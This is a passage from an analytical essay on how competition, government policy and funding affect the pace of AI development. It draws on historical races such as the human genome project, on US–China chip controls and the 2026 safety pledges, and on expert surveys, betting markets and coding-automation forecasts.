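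Without the war, the first atomic bomb would probably have arrived years later. It is harder to say how much the supposed race with Germany contributed, because a government at war can fund and staff a weapons project even if its enemy doesn't have one. The case does show that a perceived race can speed up a technology even when only one side is competing. Japan's Fifth Generation project had a similar effect on American spending in the 1980s.

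### The human genome

The race to sequence the human genome is a better test because one side had published its schedule before its rival appeared. The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005 for about $3 billion. By early 1998 it had completed only a few percent of the sequence.

In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, later called Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million. The public project had been working through the genome in mapped pieces, while Celera planned to break the whole genome into fragments and have computers put the sequences in order. Within days, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, doubled its funding for the public effort. That autumn, the public project brought its finishing date forward to 2003 and added a rough draft for 2001. In March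 1999, it moved the draft up to spring 2000.

Celera and the public project announced their drafts of the human genome together in June 2000, and the public project declared its sequence finished in April 2003. When Celera first announced its plan to sequence the genome, the public project's schedule had a little over seven years left, but the project finished in just under five. If rivalry caused the whole change, it cut the remaining time by about a third.

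Competition from Celera probably doesn't deserve all the credit for the public Human Genome Project finishing before its 2005 target. Faster sequencing machines came on the market at the same time, and both sides bought them from a company with the same parent as Celera. Two leaders of the public project, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had also proposed a quicker, rougher sequence in the mid-1990s. But big public projects often finish late, so without a rival this one might have missed its target. A reasonable guess is that competition brought the finished sequence forward by one or two years, and the draft by somewhat more.

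The race also led the scientists to produce a rough draft of the genome first. The 2000 draft had well over 100,000 gaps, and the project took almost three more years to fill most of them. Researchers did not complete the last 8% or so until 2022. The declared end of a race can therefore come much earlier if the competitors agree to count a less finished product. The same could happen when companies announce that they have reached human-level AI.

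The two efforts were also not fully separate, since the public project released its data every day and Celera used them in its own assembly. Competition brought the sequence forward, but Celera restricted access to its data for a time. The economist Heidi Williams estimated in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) that this reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20% to 30%.

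### How AI companies respond to rivals

AI companies react to one another within weeks, far faster than anyone can do major research, so most of what outsiders see in that time is the release of existing work.

Competition from ChatGPT led Google to release technology it had already developed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red". Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a language model that Google had announced almost two years earlier and had been reluctant to release.

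Other parts of Google's response could have affected research. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and that December it announced Gemini, a model built by the combined group. The merger pooled scarce chips and researchers, which may have sped up the work. Google also became more secretive. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Google's researchers would have to hold back papers until their findings were in products. That would have slowed other laboratories that built on Google's research. The design behind ChatGPT, for example, came from a paper Google's researchers published in 2017.

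Over several years, faster research advances AI timelines more than earlier releases do. If a company brings every release forward by three months but does research no faster, its customers stay three months ahead of where they would have been. If it instead does research 25% faster, the gain is three months after one year, six months after two and fifteen months after five.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, because investors thought developers might need fewer chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but it had announced the model in December and already planned to release it around the end of January.

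Spending did not fall as investors had feared. About a week after the crash in Nvidia's shares, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, up from about $53 billion in 2024. Large companies plan such budgets months ahead, so DeepSeek probably did not cause the increase, but it did not prevent the increase either. The publication of R1 may have had a greater effect on research. DeepSeek explained how it had trained the model and let anyone download it, so other developers could copy the method without repeating all of the experiments.

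Frequent releases can do little by themselves to bring abilities forward, even when they make a company look as if it is racing hard, as Google's recent ones do. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) counted Neon, released on 18 November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. If a company's research advances steadily and it releases a model every six months, its public model is on average three months behind its latest work. With a release every two weeks, the average lag is one week. Releasing more often therefore shortens the lag by less than three months, and the company can make that gain only once.

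Google did make some real progress. Gemini 4 Carbon, which it opened to selected users in late October, scored nine points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Gemini 4 Argon, released earlier that month. But one jump between two models is weak evidence of a faster trend, and Google DeepMind had reported in October that its own capability index was rising at a steady rate. Neon's main advantage was price. As a coding agent, it roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 at about half the cost per task.

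More frequent releases can still affect research indirectly. They bring in revenue sooner, some of which can pay for experiments, and they let rivals study or copy a new model earlier. They also take engineers and chips away from work on the next model.

### The United States and China

Rivalry with China gives American politicians a reason to help AI companies. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has asked for policies that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

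Apollo depended on money from Congress, but companies and their lenders have so far paid for almost all American AI data centres. Even Stargate, the $500 billion investment plan that the leaders of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced beside Trump in January 2025, was to use private money.

The government has helped more with permits. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up federal approval of large data centres. If faster approval opened every new data centre three months earlier (an assumed figure), and compute was growing 2.5-fold a year, developers would have about 26% more compute at any given time. The square-root rule in *Agreements Have a Clock* implies that research would then go about 12% faster. The true effect may be smaller, since many delays come from local opposition, slow grid connections and equipment shortages, which a federal order cannot easily resolve.

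The political cover that rivalry with China gives opponents of AI regulation may matter more than either. Politicians who want to regulate AI have to answer the accusation that they are helping China, and Trump has resisted new safety rules while stressing American leadership. This effect is hard to measure because nobody knows which rules Congress would otherwise have passed or how much they would have slowed research.

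Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, American fears of China resemble wartime fears of a German atomic bomb, and could speed up American work even if the fears are mistaken. The fears could also come true if China's leaders respond to American statements and spending by racing too.

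Export controls are meant to slow one side. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip it could still sell there, but the United States banned that one too a year later. DeepSeek trained its models on the weaker chip. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was getting chips, not money.

By the same square-root rule, a developer that loses half its research compute works at 71% of its former pace and falls another three and a half months behind every year. From October 2022 to June 2026, that would add up to about 13 months. By Epoch AI's measure, Z.ai was about seven months behind the frontier in June 2026, and MiniMax was about ten months behind. Either Chinese developers lost less than half their compute to the export controls, or they made up much of the loss through efficiency and by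 copying American models.

US export controls on chips probably don't slow frontier AI development much. American companies build the most capable models, and chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China may go to them instead. Weaker Chinese competition could make American developers hurry less, but they also compete with one another. The controls have also drawn more money into the race. In May 2024, China set up a state fund of about $47 billion for its chip industry, partly to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers.

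American policy on chip exports to China has been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is much better than the chips Nvidia had been allowed to sell there. The deal gives the government a financial interest in sales that its earlier policy tried to prevent.

### Signs of restraint in 2026

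Several companies and both governments said in 2026 that AI needed more caution. None of the steps below limits how fast anyone may develop it.

| Step | What it calls for | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, September and November | Slower gains in ability, and new laws | Nothing, though Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Six companies have promised these, with no penalty for breaking the promise |
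| OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | No release for a model that fell short of the company's standards | Nothing beyond that model, since OpenAI can change its own standards |
| US–China talks, September and November | A dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting incidents, and human control | No published limit on either country's research |

In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, now the industry's best-known advocate of a slowdown, asked only for binding tests of new models, like those regulators require for aircraft. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers also had to slow down, because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and safety work needed time to catch up. Amodei asked for a slower pace, not a halt, and said that progress would "still seem fast". The essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee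 resigned over safety, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes The New York Times.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Such statements could matter if each company would be willing to slow down when it expected the others to do the same. But they are easy to make, and a company can support a general slowdown while waiting for another to go first.

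Critics also pointed to the companies' own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A uniform slowdown would help preserve its lead, which gives companies that are behind a reason to resist the proposal even if it is sincere and correct. In November, Amodei (2026) followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation that could bind all American developers if Congress adopted them.

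The White House preferred voluntary promises. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it met the leading companies in August and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

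The accord could delay a release if an auditor found a serious fault and the board insisted on fixing it. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding", and it leaves any laws for later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it just "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to let AI work more independently.

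OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had a more visible effect than the accord. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the company had planned to release the model in October, but that it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI gave up revenue and publicity while it was trying to raise money. However, it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a new top model. Holding back a release also does not necessarily slow research, because a company can keep using the model internally.

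Talks between the United States and China have produced even less that anyone could enforce. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

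## What experts and forecasters expect

AI researchers who imagined a decade with half the funding thought AI would have made 35% to 40% less progress. Forecasters disagree much more about whether funding will slump. Their estimates of the probability range from about 4% to 90%, partly because they define a slump differently and cover different time periods.

### Half the funding for ten years

In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, asked machine learning researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much of a given input. Each person got three of five such questions, so only 59 to 71 people answered each one. The group repeated the questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 738 respondents in total.

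| Input cut by half | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Funding | 40% | 35% |
| Work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Fall in the cost of computing | 50% | 60% |

The last row describes a bigger change than the funding row. Respondents were asked to imagine that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, so a fixed budget would have ended up buying only a quarter as much computing power. Their larger answer for that row therefore doesn't show that hardware matters more than funding.

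If progress is steady, losing 35% of it over ten years leaves the field three and a half years behind. The square-root rule in *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a similar figure, a 29% slowdown from halving research compute. But the survey answers are not very consistent, since respondents in 2022 thought that halving the work on training data would do more harm than halving all funding, which pays for much of that work.

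The ranking also changed between surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents to the 2023 survey again ranked cheaper computing first, but put algorithms near the bottom, with researcher effort. Unusually many people answered 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

In an earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2% of participants thought that unlimited computing power would at least double the rate of progress. Participants also thought it more than 75% likely that the very fast growth in training compute that OpenAI researchers measured in 2018 would last another ten years, but that growth slowed much sooner.

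All these answers concern a period when AI development was much cheaper. The funding question used the example of a laboratory with a budget of $20 million a year, and Anthropic spent nearly 500 times as much in 2025. Halving a budget as large as Anthropic's would also affect chipmakers and data-centre builders, an effect that respondents in 2016 had little reason to consider.

### The odds of a slump

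The best-known forecasts of human-level AI are of little use for judging the risk of a slump. The median date in the 2023 survey was 2047, but respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which could rule out a severe funding crisis.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports a panel survey from late 2025. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That is about 17% a year, so these experts expected growth to continue, but more slowly than in the recent boom. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, expected 86 gigawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for the United States alone is 183 gigawatts by 2032, though that figure may cover different kinds of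 building from those in the survey.

The panel has been too cautious about AI's abilities. Its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although that was only five of the 15 problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Ten months later, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). These errors suggest that the panel's dates for new abilities are too late, but they don't show that its investment forecasts are also wrong.

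Betting markets offer more direct odds, though from very few people. CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026) reports a price of 20.4% on the betting site Polymarket on 16 June, when 235 people had traded and about $85,000 was at stake. CryptoSlate took the question to mean an industry-wide downturn, so the fall in share prices that autumn might not settle it.

A play-money question, *will humans deliberately cause an AI winter before 2030?*, stood at 18% in October 2025. It resolves yes only if polls show enough public fear of AI and a deliberate winter also happens, though its full title makes the figure sound like the chance of a winter if the public comes to see AI as a threat. If traders thought there was a 60% chance that polls would show enough fear, for example, a price of 18% would imply a 30% chance of a deliberate winter given that fear.

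The clearest test so far is a private bet. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which implies odds of about 17%. Remmelt thought the chance was about a quarter, and Marcus thought it was about 4%. At least two of these would have to happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
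- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Remmelt has almost certainly lost the bet. Anthropic's revenue was $4.5 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue would have to fall by 92% from its latest level for Remmelt to win. But the bet tested only part of Remmelt's view. Remmelt thought a crash would probably hit investment while subscription revenue mostly held up, and share prices and lending did fall in 2026 while sales kept growing.

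### What forecasters thought a pullback would do

Benjamin Todd argued in 2024 that a crash in AI shares would modestly push back estimates of when AI would transform the world, perhaps by a couple of years. He calculated a 15% chance that Nvidia's shares would fall by more than half, based on option prices that implied a move of about 60% in a typical year. A commenter who interpreted the option prices differently got about 5%.

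Todd's estimate combines two effects. A crash would leave companies with less money, especially start-ups without revenue, and it would be evidence that investors had become less optimistic about AI. Only the loss of money would slow research, so a forecaster who already knew why investors had lost confidence should add less than Todd's couple of years to their forecast.

Todd expected that disappointing revenue could cause a crash even while AI kept improving. A milder version of this happened in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI's sales were below plan and technology shares fell. However, the companies in most trouble were neoclouds, which rent out computing power for AI, rather than start-ups developing AI.

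Remmelt put the chance of both a large fall in AI investment and a stock market crash within five years at over 80%, later raised it to 90%, and then returned to 80%. Both falls had to last at least three months, which is much shorter than an AI winter. By December 2026, share prices had fallen but spending had not, and the forecast had more than two years left to run. Remmelt had based it partly on the lack of profit at the major AI developers, and that premise had weakened because Anthropic was now bringing in more cash than it spent.

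Other forecasters focused on technical limits or delayed business spending rather than credit. *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, an earlier forum essay, considered a winter unlikely but listed three probable causes if one occurred: larger models might stop improving, they might never cope well with unfamiliar situations, or developers might run out of good data. The credit problems of 2026 began while AI was still improving rapidly. Forrester, a consultancy, predicted in October 2025 that businesses would postpone a quarter of their planned 2026 spending on AI until 2027. Any such delays did not prevent Anthropic's revenue from rising by nearly half in a single quarter.

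Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. They call all four plausible but give no probabilities. In the scenario where progress slows, investors see lower returns, developers find it harder to expand, and current methods struggle with learning new skills and with physical tasks. AI systems in 2030 are useful assistants but still can't learn new skills reliably.

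Only the financial part of this slowdown had begun by late 2026. Time horizons on benchmarks were still growing rapidly, but time horizons on developers' internal tasks were much shorter, so the benchmark results don't rule out the second scenario.

*What happens if we have another AI winter* quotes a forecaster who expected the money to run out around 2030. If the cost of the largest training run kept growing as it had since 2020, it would reach about $500 billion by then, and the forecaster thought technology companies could not afford that. Progress would then at least taper off, as in Nesov's slowdown, unless the economy had been radically transformed first.

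### The AI Futures Project's dates

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, updated its model for forecasting when AI will fully automate coding. Coding counts as fully automated when the leading developer would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group previously relied on time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation. It now also uses revenue and coding speed-up, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

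The simplest version assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If the speed-up is u today, full automation requires U, and the speed-up minus one doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

One of the group's forecasters estimated that AI doubles programmers' speed today, that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, and that the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months. By these estimates, the gain would grow 19-fold in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, reaching full automation in May 2028.

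Today's speed-up from AI is very uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Employees in an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 reported an average of 4x, but they may overestimate how much AI helps them.

The revenue method instead starts from the leading developer's annualised revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that trend and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first automated coding. They use revenue as a measure of AI ability rather than as a source of money for chips. They expected revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, and Anthropic's third-quarter growth was at the bottom of that range.

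The full model includes a projection of compute growth, which the group had not updated since December 2025. One forecaster had since become more optimistic about AI spending, but that was before credit tightened in the autumn. The group also assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates do not account for governments or companies slowing down.

The simple formula can give a rough idea of how much a slowdown in compute growth would matter. The calculations below assume that training compute grows fivefold a year, that better methods add a threefold gain in efficiency, and that the speed-up grows in step with the two combined.

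| Assumption | Wait from August 2026 | Coding fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's central estimates | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Today's speed-up is 4, not 2 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Today's speed-up is 1.2, not 2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Compute growth halves now, but methods improve as before | 30 months | February 2029 |
| Compute growth halves now, and so does the growth from better methods | 42 months | Early 2030 |
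| Both halve in January 2028 | 25 months | Autumn 2028 |

An immediate slowdown adds between nine and 21 months to the timeline. One that starts in 2028 adds only about four months, because most of the improvement has already happened by then. A forecaster who expected the speed-up to grow half as fast from the start would expect the same 2028 slowdown to add about two years. As in Whitfill's projections, people with short timelines therefore have less reason to worry about a later funding cut.

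The full model also includes AI's contribution to AI research, so its dates would differ. With one forecaster's inputs, it gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The forecaster lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for obstacles the model leaves out.

### Whether heavy spending is a forecast

Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI may know something that outsiders don't. Sarma and colleagues treat this spending, which far exceeds that of any earlier AI boom, as an implicit forecast. But they warn that the biggest spenders also make some of the boldest predictions, so treating the spending and the predictions as separate evidence would count the same belief twice.

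High spending on AI is stronger evidence that transformative AI is coming soon if companies would be unlikely to spend as much without expecting it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that it will arrive within ten years. If companies would spend this much with 90% probability when it is coming and 20% when it is not, seeing the spending should raise the observer's estimate to 66%. If fear of rivals would raise that 20% to 60%, the estimate should rise only to 39%. Both calculations assume that executives can tell whether transformative AI is coming, but British railway investors in the 1840s could not make the equivalent judgment about railways.

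Sarma and colleagues add that a few very rich technology companies may have no other use for their money as attractive as AI. Edwards (2026) provides some evidence for this in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reporting an analyst's view that investment outside AI was declining across a worryingly broad range of industries. Companies may therefore be spending on AI partly because other investments look worse.

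### How independent the opinions are

Many of these forecasts rest on the same evidence. The AI Futures Project, Sarma and colleagues, and Bengio and colleagues all use METR's time horizons and data from Epoch AI. An error in either would skew all three forecasts in the same direction. AI Impacts ran the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions, and some people answered more than one of them.

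The forecasters also influence one another. One AI Futures forecaster chose a five-month doubling time partly out of deference to two other researchers, and was then encouraged when methods based on time horizons, revenue and coding speed-up all gave similar dates. But that forecaster had guessed the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of the review by Sarma and colleagues, though people directed and checked the work.

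Shared errors greatly reduce the value of having many forecasts. If n equally reliable forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. The true correlation is unknown, but agreement among people who read the same charts is weak confirmation.

Forecasters who disagree may still have personal interests in the outcome. Todd had about half of his stock market investments in AI companies when he wrote about a crash, and Remmelt planned to use any winnings to organise communities against weakened AI companies. Both disclosed this, and their reasons can be judged separately from their interests. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys had a less obvious interest, because the funding they were asked about paid many of their salaries.
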